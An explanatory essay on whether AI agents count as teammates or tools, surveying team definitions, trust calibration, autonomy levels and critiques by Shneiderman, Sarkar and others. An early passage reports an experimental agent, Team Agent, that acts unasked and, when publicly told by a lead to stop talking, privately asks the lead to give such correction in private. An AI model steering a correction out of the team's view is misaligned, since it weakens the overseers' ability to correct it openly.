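# Can autonomous machines be teammates, or only tools?

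## The question and the terms it uses

Human-AI teaming is a field of research and design on people and automated systems working on the same job. Most of its researchers come from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Philosophers and psychologists have joined them, and software companies have more recently adopted some of the field's vocabulary. A human-AI team is a group of at least one person and one AI system that work interdependently, so that what one can achieve depends on what the other does. Researchers have not settled whether the machine is a member of the team or equipment that the team uses. Roughly, a team is two or more members with distinct roles who depend on one another in pursuing a common goal. A tool is something a person uses for their own purpose, and it has no role or responsibility of its own.

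Some recent systems don't fit either description well. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by some of the system's developers, describes a program it calls Team Agent, which ran for five months in more than 20 teams at a large technology company. Team Agent has its own account and sits in a team's group chat, where anyone can tag it with a request. Without being asked, it also files bug reports based on what people write in the chat, schedules meetings it infers they need, and sends individuals private messages. When an engineering lead told it in front of the team to stop talking, it sent the lead a private message thanking them for the feedback and asking the lead, "as a team member", to raise such things privately next time.

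The people who worked with Team Agent disagreed about what it was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and spoke of its "soul". A user elsewhere compared it to ordinary coding utilities and said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human."

"Tool" fits badly because a person who uses a tool starts the action, decides its purpose and is responsible for the result. Team Agent often starts the action itself, picking out what needs attention and tagging people to assign them work. It also doesn't serve just one person's purpose, and a participant compared it to an intern taking orders from nine people. "Teammate" fits badly too. Colleagues can hold each other accountable partly because each has something to lose, such as a reputation or the others' goodwill, and Team Agent has nothing like that. Another participant remarked that it cannot reject you. Qadri and colleagues propose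 replacing both words with a new term, "non-human organizational actor". That label may be more accurate, but most of the difficulty remains, because people who build such an actor or work beside it still have to decide which expectations of a colleague should apply to it.

Team Agent is an experimental system, but companies already sell similar agents. Fortune's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee* (2026) calls one of them a tool and also compares it to an employee.

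### Three questions

People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. McCarthy (2023), in *Tools or Teammates?*, asked fellow human factors researchers on a professional forum which word they preferred for machines. Nancy Cooke replied that the members of a team have different roles, depend on one another and work toward a common goal, and that machines can meet this definition just as animals can. Michael Rayo, replying as a designer, thought the word "tool" dangerous because it hides how much a machine that draws inferences changes the thinking of the people around it. He preferred to design for the joint activity of people and machines. Christopher Miller agreed with Cooke and added, as a further strong reason, that users already treat machines as teammates, whatever researchers call them.

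Cooke's reply concerns a conceptual question, whether a machine can meet the conditions for being a teammate. Rayo's concerns a design question, whether thinking about machines in a particular way leads engineers to build better systems. Miller's extra reason is psychological. It concerns how people respond to machines that behave like colleagues, which leads to the question of how the word "teammate" affects people's trust and conduct.

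Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on AI in military work, a US National Academies expert committee judged that current AI systems fall substantially short of the criteria for an effective teammate. But it still recommended the team metaphor for research and design, because the criteria give engineers a goal. Conversely, even if a machine met every proposed condition for being a teammate, a company might do better to call it a tool if its staff check a tool's output carefully but hardly check a colleague's.

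Team Agent shows the difference between the psychological question, whether people see a machine as a teammate, and the conceptual one, whether it is a teammate. Each team had its own copy, with its own memory and settings. All the copies had the same design, yet one user saw a personality and another saw a utility. If being a teammate depends on what a machine can do, these impressions cannot settle whether Team Agent is one. The National Academies quote Wynne and Lyons, who in 2018 defined "teammate-likeness" as the extent to which a person perceives a machine as a helpful, communicative, interdependent partner "rather than simply an instrumental tool", so a high score describes the person's perception of the machine.

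The questions sometimes bear on each other. For example, psychological evidence that the word "teammate" makes people check less would be a reason not to use it in a product. But going from the evidence to the design choice takes an extra step of reasoning, which arguments in this field often skip.

### Automation, agents and two kinds of work

Automation is the broadest of the technical terms. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define it as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A ship's navigation system and a spam filter both count. McCarthy uses the word more narrowly, for technology that needs human supervision, and contrasts it with autonomous systems, which make decisions within some domain and can cope with problems that are new to them.

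The National Academies describe autonomy in terms of whom an actor is independent of and for which actions. A person who may take an action only when ordered to has low autonomy for that action. Space hardware that enters safe mode on its own when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that function, though nobody would call it intelligent or a teammate.

An agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without anyone specifying each step. Stowers, Brady and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Teamwork Competencies in Human-Machine Teams*, have much the same thing in mind when they write of machines that perceive and act on the world autonomously. (Lee and See use "agent" more widely, to include a person who acts on somebody else's behalf.)

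A language-model agent chooses its actions using a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Other software turns the model's output into commands, runs them and returns the results to the model, which produces the next step. Anthropic's *Tag @Claude in. Get results back in the thread*, the product page for Claude Tag, illustrates this cycle with a slow checkout page. Someone in the chat asks the agent to investigate and suggests where to look, but doesn't list the steps. The agent pulls the response times, compares the latest version of the code with the previous one, reproduces the slow database query and starts to prepare a fix, ticking off each step in the chat.

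Most of that example, including finding the slow query, is taskwork, which means doing one's own part of the job. The rest is teamwork, which means coordinating with the others, backing them up and keeping them informed. Posting the checklist where colleagues can see it is a small piece of teamwork, and so is knowing when to keep quiet. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes how the company grades the agent's decisions about whether to join a conversation unprompted. The criteria include how useful the comment would be, how confident the agent is in it and whether a person is better placed to reply.

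Skill at a task does not guarantee skill at teamwork. Stowers and colleagues give the example of OpenAI Five, a set of five neural networks that together beat a team of top human players at the video game Dota 2. The networks coordinated well with each other but performed worse in a later match with human partners. This is a single, old case, but it shows why Stowers and colleagues list communication, coordination and adaptation as abilities a machine needs besides skill at its task.

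### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, although everyday speech uses "trust" for both. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it. They borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs about the machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow.

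Circumstances often keep people from relying on a machine as much as they trust it, or lead them to rely on it more. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still work by hand because switching it on is too slow or takes more effort than it saves. An overloaded operator might hand a job to a machine she doubts. Researchers therefore can't infer greater trust from greater use in an experiment alone, or greater reliance from higher trust ratings on a questionnaire.

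Some researchers place trust at a different point in this chain. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined it in 1995 as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which makes it an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, connects the two definitions through risk. In its account, a person forms the intention by weighing her attitude against the risk she perceives, so two people with the same opinion of a machine can reasonably differ over whether to use it if one has more to lose.

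Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how trustworthy the system is on a given task. Overtrust, as Lee and See call it, is trust that exceeds what the system can do. It encourages misuse, which means relying on a machine more than its abilities justify. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust, which is trust that falls short of what the system can do, encourages disuse. Some paper-mill operators, for instance, rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

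The phrase "on the task at hand" matters a good deal for agents. Suppose an agent's bug reports are right nine times in ten, but it picks the right person to fix the bug only half the time. A colleague who trusts it moderately on everything will check the reports too much and the assignments too little. Her trust lacks functional specificity, Lee and See's term for trust that varies with what the machine is doing. "Teammate" and "tool" both describe the whole system, so either word may lead people to overlook these differences, and only experiments can show which does so more.

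### From dividing the work to sharing it

Early research on people and machines focused on how to divide tasks between them. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. It compared the functions that people perform better with those that machines perform better, so an engineer could give each function to whichever did it best. Stowers and colleagues, who cite Fitts among the field's beginnings, describe the machines of this early work as tools for taskwork. Machines belonged to the technical part of the workplace, while people made up the social part.

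J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became a central figure in computing, wanted people and computers to work together more closely. The computers of 1960 could solve only problems that someone had already formulated, and he hoped later ones would help formulate problems too. He wrote that people should be able to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart set out a programme for "augmenting human intellect", in which the computer was one artefact in a larger system that also included the person's language, methods and training.

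Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the whole dispute to these two proposals, with Licklider on the side of the teammate and Engelbart on the side of the tool. The contrast has some merit but is probably too neat. Tong calls Licklider's partnership co-equal, but also reports that Licklider left it to people to set the goals, form the hypotheses and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine preparatory work. Many present-day advocates of tools could accept that division of labour.

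The partnership had a practical setting in military aviation, where by the late 1980s the US Air Force was co-sponsoring an international conference on whether pilots and electronic crew members could work together. *The Human-Electronic Crew: Is the Team Maturing?* (edited by Emerson, Reinecke and colleagues, 1992) contains the proceedings of a September 1990 workshop. *The Human-Electronic Crew: Can We Trust the Team?* (edited by Taylor and Reising, 1995) contains those of a 1994 meeting in Cambridge. The National Academies cite the 1995 volume when they note that the idea of AI as a teammate goes back several decades. The idea is a little older than that volume, which came out of the third workshop in its series.

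Later researchers called their subject human-autonomy teaming. A group at NASA proposed three tenets: two-way communication about goals and reasons, transparency about what the automation is doing and why, and an interface that lets the operator reassign functions as the work changes. In 2021, Stowers and colleagues dated the shift from "tools" to "teammates" to the preceding decade and described the machine as having entered the social part of the workplace.

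Language models then changed the kind of machine under discussion. The first workplace products were mostly chatbots and coding assistants that served one user and waited for instructions, whereas Team Agent and Claude Tag share a space with several people and can start work on their own. Much of the experimental evidence concerns the simpler arrangement. Hughes and Habli, cited by Qadri and colleagues, reviewed 53 experiments on human-AI teaming and found that nearly half paired one person with one machine, working in sequence with the person always going first. It is doubtful how far results from such pairs apply to an agent that assigns work in a group chat, and some researchers would not call the pair a team.

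## What counts as a team

Whether one person and one program make a team depends on the definition. Definitions of human-machine teams are based on older definitions of human teams, usually one that the psychologist Eduardo Salas and three colleagues published in 1992. They define a team as at least two people who pursue "a common and valued goal" and interact dynamically, interdependently and adaptively. Each person has a specific role or function, and the team has a limited life span or membership.

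Interdependence is a central requirement of this definition. The National Academies committee gives the example of several people who each report to the same superior officer and get separate orders back. They are not a team, because none of them needs the others to act. The word "people" excludes machines, so the committee drops it. In its version, an AI system can belong to a team if it takes on roles and responsibilities and can work interdependently. "Responsibilities" here probably means assigned duties, such as navigating, because the committee leaves legal and moral responsibility with humans.

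### Definitions for mixed teams

In an early definition from 2007, quoted by the National Academies, Cuevas and colleagues wrote that a human-AI team has at least one person and at least one AI system, "requiring collaboration and coordination" to complete the task. The definition mentions no roles and sets no minimum for what the machine can do. Whether a person and a machine count as a team therefore depends almost entirely on the meaning of "collaboration", which the quoted sentence does not define.

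In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a team as people and language-model agents who collaborate towards shared goals and adjust to each other as they plan, carry out and evaluate the work. They note that an AI system, unlike a human teammate, can't be entirely responsible for what it does, but they don't treat this as a reason to exclude it from the team.

A stricter definition came from researchers who thought the field was confusing teams with ordinary automation. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, presents the one that he and his colleagues published in 2022. It has four parts:

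- At least one human and at least one autonomous agent take part.
- They depend on each other both in their activities and in the outcomes.
- Each is "recognized as a unique team member occupying a distinct role on the team".
- The members strive for a common goal as a collective.

O'Neill and colleagues counted a machine as an autonomous agent if it reached at least level 5 on a ten-level scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead. From level 7 it acts without asking, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

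If the person does nothing, a level 5 machine waits, whereas a level 6 machine acts. Some later summaries group the two as "partial autonomy" and describe a machine that acts unless somebody vetoes it, which is true only of level 6. The real minimum is level 5, which is quite low. A program reaches it by proposing to restart a computer and doing so when the user clicks "OK".

The scale also measures who decides and acts, not how difficult the decision is. A thermostat turns on the heating without anyone's approval, so it sits well above level 5 for that function. O'Neill lists as an open question whether the autonomy levels are enough to separate a teammate from a tool.

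The requirement that people recognise the machine as a team member excludes the thermostat. But O'Neill and colleagues could not apply this requirement consistently in their review of 76 experiments, because the studies did not always make clear whether participants saw the machine that way. They listed this as a limitation and presumed that participants probably did. In practice, they selected studies mostly by the machine's role and autonomy.

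Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) objected in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* that this approach concentrates on what the technology can do and neglects how team members support each other. They define teaming as a process in which one or more people and one or more at least partly autonomous AI systems act as team members and work interdependently toward a common goal. The members have different and complementary capabilities, and their roles adapt as they work, which requires coordination and communication in both directions.

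Berretta and colleagues then add several conditions. The parties must share their intents with each other and have a shared awareness of the situation. They must develop shared mental models, which are matching expectations about how the task, the equipment and the other members work. There must also be trust within the team.

In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) doubt that anyone could use this definition to sort cases. They ask how the phrase about acting as team members would help a researcher tell an AI teammate from a tool. Their complaint seems right, because a researcher can't apply the phrase without already knowing what a team member is. The conditions about intent, mental models and trust do exclude some cases, including some surprising ones.

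### Three senses of "teammate"

The definitions differ partly because "teammate" has more than one sense. A teammate by function fills a role that the others depend on. A teammate by perception is one that the others regard as a teammate. A teammate by standing owes the others something, such as a warning when the work is running late, and they owe it something in return, such as credit or an explanation.

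Salas and Cuevas define membership by function, and O'Neill adds perception. The third sense, standing, is easier to see in research on human teams. Cohen and Bailey's 1997 definition, which *Developing and testing an instrument to measure the presence of conditions* applies to health-care improvement teams, includes all three senses: members depend on each other in their tasks (function), they and others see them as a unit (perception), and they share responsibility for outcomes (standing).

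In ordinary teams the three usually go together, but one can be present without another. A footballer who is injured for the season fills no role on the pitch, but she and her teammates still have obligations to each other. A technician who restarts the servers every night may be essential to a team whose members have never thought of him as part of it. The users who gave Team Agent a name and pronouns regarded it as something like a colleague, although it had nothing to lose if it let them down.

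People's perceptions of AI are also harder to interpret than they seem. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of human-AI teaming, reports that people tend to view AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate. But most people would count junior employees as members of the team even though they are subordinates. A questionnaire that offers only "subordinate" and "teammate" would not let respondents say that AI is both.

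### The definitions applied to seven cases

The table below applies five definitions to the same candidates. Taken literally, Salas's definition would exclude a dog because it isn't a person, and O'Neill's because it isn't a computer. To test the other conditions, the table uses "member" in place of "people", "AI system" and "autonomous agent". Most of the verdicts are interpretations of the wording, since the researchers did not rule on these cases.

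| Candidate | Salas and colleagues | Cuevas and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues | Berretta and colleagues | Cohen and Bailey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle or map | No | No | No; takes no action | No | No |
| Thermostat | No; adapts to the room, not to people | Only if setting a dial is coordination | No; autonomous enough, but nobody sees it as a member | No | No |
| Autopilot | Probably | Yes | Only if the crew see it as a member | No; does not share intents both ways | No |
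| Classifier whose output a person approves | Doubtful; hardly adapts to the person | Yes, if approval counts as collaboration | Only if it also carries out the decision and people see it as a member | No | No |
| Search dog | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the rescuers see it as a member | Doubtful; trust and signals, but perhaps no shared mental model | No; cannot share responsibility |
| Hired contractor who does not care about the goal | Doubtful; may not value the goal | Yes | Doubtful; may not strive for the goal | Doubtful; may not share the goal | Only if the others count her as part of the unit |
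| Language-model agent in a group chat | Probably, if others depend on its role | Yes | Only if the team see it as a member | Doubtful; communicates, but trust and shared models vary | No; cannot share responsibility |

The definitions agree only in excluding the rifle and the map. The National Academies exclude them because, although a soldier may rely heavily on a gun, helmet or map, these have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding with the soldier. For more capable machines, whether one qualifies often depends on details that seem unimportant. *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of face-recognition systems at airport checkpoints, which recommend "match" or "mismatch" for a security agent to approve or veto. If the agent then lets the traveller through, the system has only made a suggestion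 and is at level 4. If the agent's approval makes the system open a gate, the system reaches level 5 and meets O'Neill's minimum for autonomy, even though the software does the same analysis in both cases.

A definition with few conditions covers systems that few people would call teammates. Cuevas's wording plausibly covers both the checkpoint classifier and the autopilot. Published research also uses the term "human-AI team" for very different arrangements. In one study described by Hughes and Habli, a person and an AI system use facial recognition to decide who may enter a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI system carry out aerial reconnaissance photography. These teams differ greatly in size, roles and the degree to which the AI acts as a member.

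Adding conditions solves this problem but may exclude people who seem to belong on the team. Suppose a contract electrician wires a new clinic, coordinates daily with the plumber and the builders, and does good work, but doesn't care whether the clinic ever opens. Most people on the site would probably call her part of the team, but a definition that requires every member to value or strive for the common goal may exclude her.

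A "common goal" can mean a goal that everyone's work serves or one that everyone has adopted. *Teams in a New Era* treats a shared goal as a defining feature of teams because without one, people would be engaged in separate pursuits. But it also discusses how the division of rewards can lead people to help or obstruct each other. The electrician's contract can partly substitute for a shared goal. If she is paid only when the whole job passes inspection, she has a reason to help the plumber, whatever she thinks of the clinic.

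On the weaker reading of "common goal" she is clearly a member, but a machine easily meets the condition too, since it can do work that serves a goal without being aware of the goal. *The Teamwork Model*, a paper on health-care teams, says the word "team" first referred to animals yoked together to pull a load. Oxen in such a team also meet the condition, because they work interdependently towards the farmer's goal, even though nobody supposes they have adopted it.

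### The search dog

The dog is a better test than the ox because it does skilled work and uses some judgement of its own. After a block of flats collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, people from several agencies worked with trained search dogs and drones in the rescue effort. The National Academies, which use animals more widely in their case for the team idea, argue from Robin Murphy's analysis of the response that the rest of the operation depended on the roles of the dogs and drones. Neither, they add, had to search as a person would, or by the same cues, to count as an important part of the team.

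This is strong evidence that a teammate by function need not resemble a human, but weaker evidence about minds. The National Academies distinguish a theory of mind (attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others) from a theory of behaviour (understanding what others do in context and using that to anticipate them), and credit animals only with the second. A dog that learns what its handler does before sending it into a building may coordinate very well without any idea of what the handler believes. The dog may therefore have Berretta's "shared mental models" if the term means matching expectations about what happens next, but probably doesn't if each party must also represent what the other thinks.

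The dog also shows that standing has two parts, being owed things and owing them, and that a team member can have the first without the second. People generally think a handler owes a working dog food, rest and treatment when it is hurt, but nobody thinks a dog that wanders off has broken a promise. An AI agent may well have neither part, so the dog's place in the rescue team isn't enough to establish a place for the agent. The functional test applies to machines too, but each machine still has to pass it.

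A thick definition could be defended as a description of good teamwork, which a team can exist without. Berretta and colleagues, who define teaming as a process, can reasonably be read this way. On this reading, a crew whose members distrust each other is still a team, but it is teaming badly. The definition would then no longer determine which groups are teams. Making trust a condition for being a team also creates a problem for research. O'Neill counts 24 studies out of 76 that measured trust, and researchers can test whether distrust harms a team only if groups with little trust still count as teams. Only 6 of the 76 measured shared mental models, so if those are a condition too, nobody could check whether the groups in most of these studies met it.

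### Membership by degrees

Nancy Cooke and colleagues treat team properties as a matter of degree, which avoids having to find a line between teams and non-teams. They call this "teamness" and describe it in detail in work published in 2024. Cohen and colleagues, who include Cooke, apply the idea to people who make decisions with AI systems. In their account, the more the interactions between person and machine lead to results that nobody can split into the person's part and the machine's part, the higher the teamness. Teamness doesn't require distinct roles, and it can vary between teams or within one team over time.

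An airport checkpoint agent who approves every recommendation without looking adds nothing, and the decision is really the machine's. Suppose instead that a doubtful score makes an agent look again at the traveller's face, she notices poor lighting and takes a second photograph, and the new score changes her mind. The result now comes from the exchange between her and the machine. A yes-or-no definition of a team would classify both cases the same way because the equipment and formal roles are the same, but the cases differ in teamness.

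Cohen and colleagues distinguish teamness from human-likeness and from teammate-likeness, which is how much people perceive a machine as a teammate. A person may say "please" to a program and afterwards describe it as an object. Cohen and colleagues consider such politeness a poor indication of how well the person and program work together. They report mixed evidence on whether seeing a machine as a teammate is associated with better team decisions.

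Software updates are another reason to treat teamness as a matter of degree. Participants in the research behind *From human teams to hybrid intelligence teams* (2026) asked whether an algorithm update changes the team's membership, since it can alter interactions dramatically. An updated group-chat agent would keep its account and name, but its colleagues would have to relearn what it detects and when it interrupts. Teamness could fall after such an update and recover later, and no one would have to decide whether the old member had left.

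Still, indivisible results are not enough to separate teammates from tools. If a soldier finds her way through fog with a map, nobody can say what share of the success was due to the map. Cohen and colleagues can exclude the map because it doesn't interact with her, but then they are using interdependence to separate teammates from tools, as Salas did. They also leave to future research the question of how teamness relates to trust and to people's perceptions of the machine.

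Measuring by degree is least useful for standing, because an organisation deciding who may approve a payment, or who has to explain a missed deadline, needs a yes or a no. A single scale would also hide why a candidate falls short. The search dog coordinates well but can't take responsibility for a mistake, while the contractor can take responsibility but may not care about the goal. If both got a middling score, a team leader would learn very little about what to expect from either.

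## The case for tools and for other comparisons

A machine might fill a role on a team and still be something that designers should not think of as a teammate. Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, is probably the best-known defender of this view. Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his book *Human-Centered AI*, argues roughly as follows:

1. When people hear that a machine is a teammate, they expect it to have a human colleague's abilities.
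2. Designers cannot give it those abilities.
3. Users therefore misjudge what the machine can do and who is in control of it.
4. Designers can offer the same help under other descriptions, without raising the false expectation.

Shneiderman's claim about expectations draws on Clifford Nass, whose team at Stanford had shown that people respond socially to computers designed to be like humans. In later work with Victoria Groom, Nass wrote that "robots fail as teammates". Groom and Nass thought the label "teammate" implies that a robot can fill a human role, and that people are bound to react badly when it can't. This probably applies less to dog handlers, who already work with a partner that isn't human, than to most office workers, who have only ever had human teammates.

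Shneiderman's evidence that designers will fall short includes a list of ten challenges for machine teammates by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. For example, to work as well as a human teammate, a machine would have to be predictable, controllable and able to negotiate with people about goals. But the list dates from 2004, and Klein and colleagues meant it partly to stimulate research. It shows that these abilities are hard to build, not that designers will fail to build them. Language-model agents can now at least discuss goals in ordinary language, though their predictability is more doubtful. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, says in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team?* that a model may answer one question extremely well and a slightly reworded version terribly.

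Shneiderman also lists three differences between people and computers: computers bear no legal or moral responsibility, people supply the creativity, and computers have capabilities of their own, such as huge databases and superhuman sensors. Better engineering could narrow a gap in creativity, but it wouldn't by itself make a computer liable for anything. He supports the claim about creativity partly by noting that people get the credit for scientific papers and music made with powerful machines. This is weak evidence, because credit is a convention about whom to name and doesn't show how much the machine contributed.

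He cites Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan on misled users, who warns that people may misuse a human-like robot because they are attached to it, wrongly expect it to take responsibility, or misjudge what it is suitable for. These warnings concern human-like robots in general, and only experiments can show how often the word "teammate" causes such mistakes.

Shneiderman suggests three other descriptions: supertools, tele-bots and active appliances. A supertool greatly extends what a person can do, as a telescope or a bulldozer does. One of his examples is the Bloomberg Terminal, which shows financial data in many linked windows. More than 300,000 people pay $20,000 a year to use it. A tele-bot is controlled by a person, often from a distance, although it may do a good deal by itself. With the da Vinci surgical robot, for example, a surgeon guides the instruments from a console. Active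 appliances, such as dishwashers and pacemakers, do their jobs without anyone regarding them as colleagues.

He thinks these descriptions also lead to better designs, because designers who imagine a colleague tend to copy people. One team building a rescue robot had it describe its surroundings to the operators in text messages, although a photo or video would have given them more detail sooner. The example is persuasive for one operator with one robot. Someone watching ten robots might well prefer ten short messages to ten videos, so a designer would have to compare messages with video.

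Shneiderman accuses Nass of leaving out this kind of comparison. He uses the term "Nass's fallacy" for inferring that designers ought to make robots social because people are willing to respond to them socially. The criticism also weakens Christopher Miller's point that researchers should allow the team idea because users already treat machines as teammates. Designers have to take users' habits into account, but they may reasonably decide to discourage a habit. Still, if nobody has compared the designs, Shneiderman can't assume that the less human-like one would do better.

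His advice is narrower than his slogans. He says users "should feel fine" about calling their computers teammates, and he accepts that designers can build proven features from teammate designs into devices that people control. Mica Endsley, who led the National Academies committee, replies that thinking of people and machines as a team helps designers plan for them to support and back up each other.

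### High automation with high human control

On the ten-level scale that O'Neill and colleagues used, the machine gains authority at each step and the person loses it. Shneiderman's scheme has two dimensions instead, one for how much the machine does automatically and one for how much control a person has. A design can therefore be high on both. Four kinds of camera illustrate the possible combinations:

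| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little automation** | A disposable film camera has one focus and one exposure, and the user just points it and presses | A manual film camera leaves focus, aperture and shutter speed to the photographer |
| **Much automation** | A roadside speed camera detects a fast car and photographs it without anyone choosing the picture | A phone camera sets focus and exposure, and the photographer chooses the picture and can override the settings |

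The phone automates most of the technical work of the manual camera, but its owner still decides what to photograph and when. She can tap a different face to change the focus, see the effect before she presses the button, and delete the photo. In Shneiderman's scheme, a designer can give her more control by adding a preview or an override, rather than by removing some of the automation, as a one-dimensional scale would require.

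This works because the person and the machine control different things. The photographer picks the subject, and the camera works out the settings. Similarly, the operator of Shneiderman's drones chooses the points on a route, and the drone flies between them. Team Agent is harder to classify because it often picks the task as well as doing it. People can control such an agent by limiting in advance what it may do, approving each action, or undoing its mistakes. But limits set in advance may not fit the situation, approvals take time, and nobody can undo a private message that a colleague has already read.

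High control can also require many people. Shneiderman praises NASA's Mars rovers for combining high control with high automation, and notes that dozens of operators control the rovers' various systems. A space agency can afford that many operators, but a company that buys agents to save labour will probably want one employee to oversee several of them, leaving her with less control over each one than the design would allow.

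### The people behind the system

Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Cambridge and University College London, has a different objection. In *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”* (2023), he argues that talk of collaboration with AI takes credit away from the people whose work produced the system. This objection would stand even if machines had every ability of a good colleague. In December 2022, Google Scholar already listed more than 2,250 papers containing the phrase “human-AI collaboration”.

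Sarkar starts from how people share credit for ordinary software. Programmers at Adobe get paid and credited for building Photoshop, and designers get paid and credited for what they make with it. He calls this split between toolmaker and tool user the tool model of credit. AI systems usually depend on a third party, the data labeller, who supplies examples of how to do the job. To build a system that detects harmful posts, for instance, developers need a large set of posts that people have judged. The system then reproduces those judgements. If its users describe it as a collaborator, they credit the software with skill that it got from the labellers.

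Many labellers work in poor countries for low pay. Sarkar cites a *Time* investigation that found that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour labelling material for ChatGPT's toxicity filters, and that many suffered lasting mental health problems. He also cites interviews in which AI developers described the experts who labelled their data, including health workers and farmers, as lazy and "non-compliant".

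He calls the general pattern labour distancing. His clearest example is the automat, a type of American restaurant where customers took meals from a wall of coin-operated machines. Low-paid cooks and dishwashers worked behind the wall, so their work looked like automation.

Some systems need much less labelled data. Sarkar argues that computer-generated examples and games in which a system learns from its own score work only in narrow settings, and that text and images already on the internet often come from people who did not agree to this use. Automatic feedback now appears to work more widely than he suggests, since developers also use it to train language models on mathematics and code that a program can check. But those models still start from text that people wrote, so they still depend on human labour, and the main change Sarkar should make is to whose labour he emphasises.

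Sarkar concludes that people should call AI a tool, because nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration". He goes further than Shneiderman and distrusts even words like "supertool". He thinks researchers, companies and the media all gain from presenting AI as different from other tools. They may well gain from it, but that doesn't show that the difference is imaginary.

Sarkar's account of credit also fits the word "tool" badly. If the tool model includes only a toolmaker and a user, people who call an AI system a tool will leave out the labellers too. His argument supports naming the labellers, whatever we call the software. Sarkar partly accepts this. He says that anyone who must speak of an AI collaborator should acknowledge the people whose knowledge the system reproduces, and he describes human-AI collaboration as "human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised". Even that seems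 generous, because a labeller and a user are more like a supplier and a customer. They never meet, can't adjust to each other and may have no goal in common.

Sarkar also grants that many people who use the word "collaboration" mean well by it. A later example is The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), which argues for AI that can collaborate with doctors, teachers and building contractors instead of automating them out of a job. Sarkar shares the wish to protect users, but wants to express it without leaving out the labellers.

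### Does a misleading word make the machine a tool?

If the word "teammate" misleads users, designers and companies have a reason to avoid it, but that doesn't settle what the machine is. Most of Shneiderman's argument is about which words and images to use. His point about responsibility does concern what the machine is, because a teammate by standing must owe the others something. But search dogs can't take responsibility either, and they still have a role of their own, unlike tools. A machine could likewise be neither a tool nor a full teammate.

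The word "tool" can also mislead. *Emerging Scholars' Showcase*, a 2026 article, reports that researchers describe AI in the role of a tool as doing only what it is told. A manager who expects this of Team Agent will check the work she asked for, but she may not think to look for the meetings it scheduled or the private messages it sent without being asked.

In the discussion that McCarthy started, Michael Rayo objected to the word "tool". His objection applies even to a system that waits for instructions, because such a system can influence how people frame a problem and what they notice. If a diagnostic program suggests a faulty pump, for example, an engineer may spend an hour on the pump and never look at the valve. She makes every decision herself, but the program, unlike a hammer, influences which possibilities she considers.

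Etzioni calls "partner" a mistake and prefers "powerful tool". He says AI has had too much influence on court sentencing, while some doctors have discounted its advice too much. Calling the system a "tool" would not obviously have helped those doctors, who were already treating it as something they could ignore.

People on either side of this dispute often want similar safeguards. In Communications of the ACM, Kartik Talamadupula, whose company sells software for mixed workforces of people and AI, argues for teaming but wants to confine AI systems to restricted settings. He thinks real teaming is still far off. Karen Panetta of Tufts University considers it essential both to partner with AI and to have a human make medical diagnoses. Etzioni wants people to weigh AI's output carefully, and he is happy to call the relationship symbiotic, which Tong notes was Licklider's term.

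A designer can make a machine like a tool in some ways and like a teammate in others. Neelam Naikar, Robert Hoffman, Emilie Roth, Gary Klein and two colleagues framed the question as one of degree in the title of their essay collection, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, which appeared online in June 2025 and in the June 2026 issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Klein and Hoffman had also helped to write the list of ten challenges that Shneiderman cites. Asking which features to make more tool-like is more useful than classifying the whole machine, because the features can vary separately. An agent could wait for instructions, as a tool does, and still warn its user early that a job will be late, as a good colleague would.

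### Sidekicks

Some researchers would rather replace both "tool" and "teammate". In *Beyond the Tool vs. Teammate Debate*, Bruni, Freiman and Riddle (2023), who design military prototypes, say they found the debate "quite sterile". They propose the sidekick, modelled on characters such as Batman's assistants Robin and Alfred. A sidekick does some of the work and makes the rest easier for the hero. It learns the hero's preferences, anticipates the hero's needs and stays out of the way.

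Bruni and colleagues reviewed more than a dozen of their projects and voted on the design principles they had in common. They settled on six:

- Automate work that doesn't need a human brain.
- Fit the user's way of working, and let the user switch the automation off.
- Be reliable and open about the system's limits.
- Collect feedback and learn from it.
- Prefer a simple display to a clever one.
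- Show each user the information that suits her and her task.

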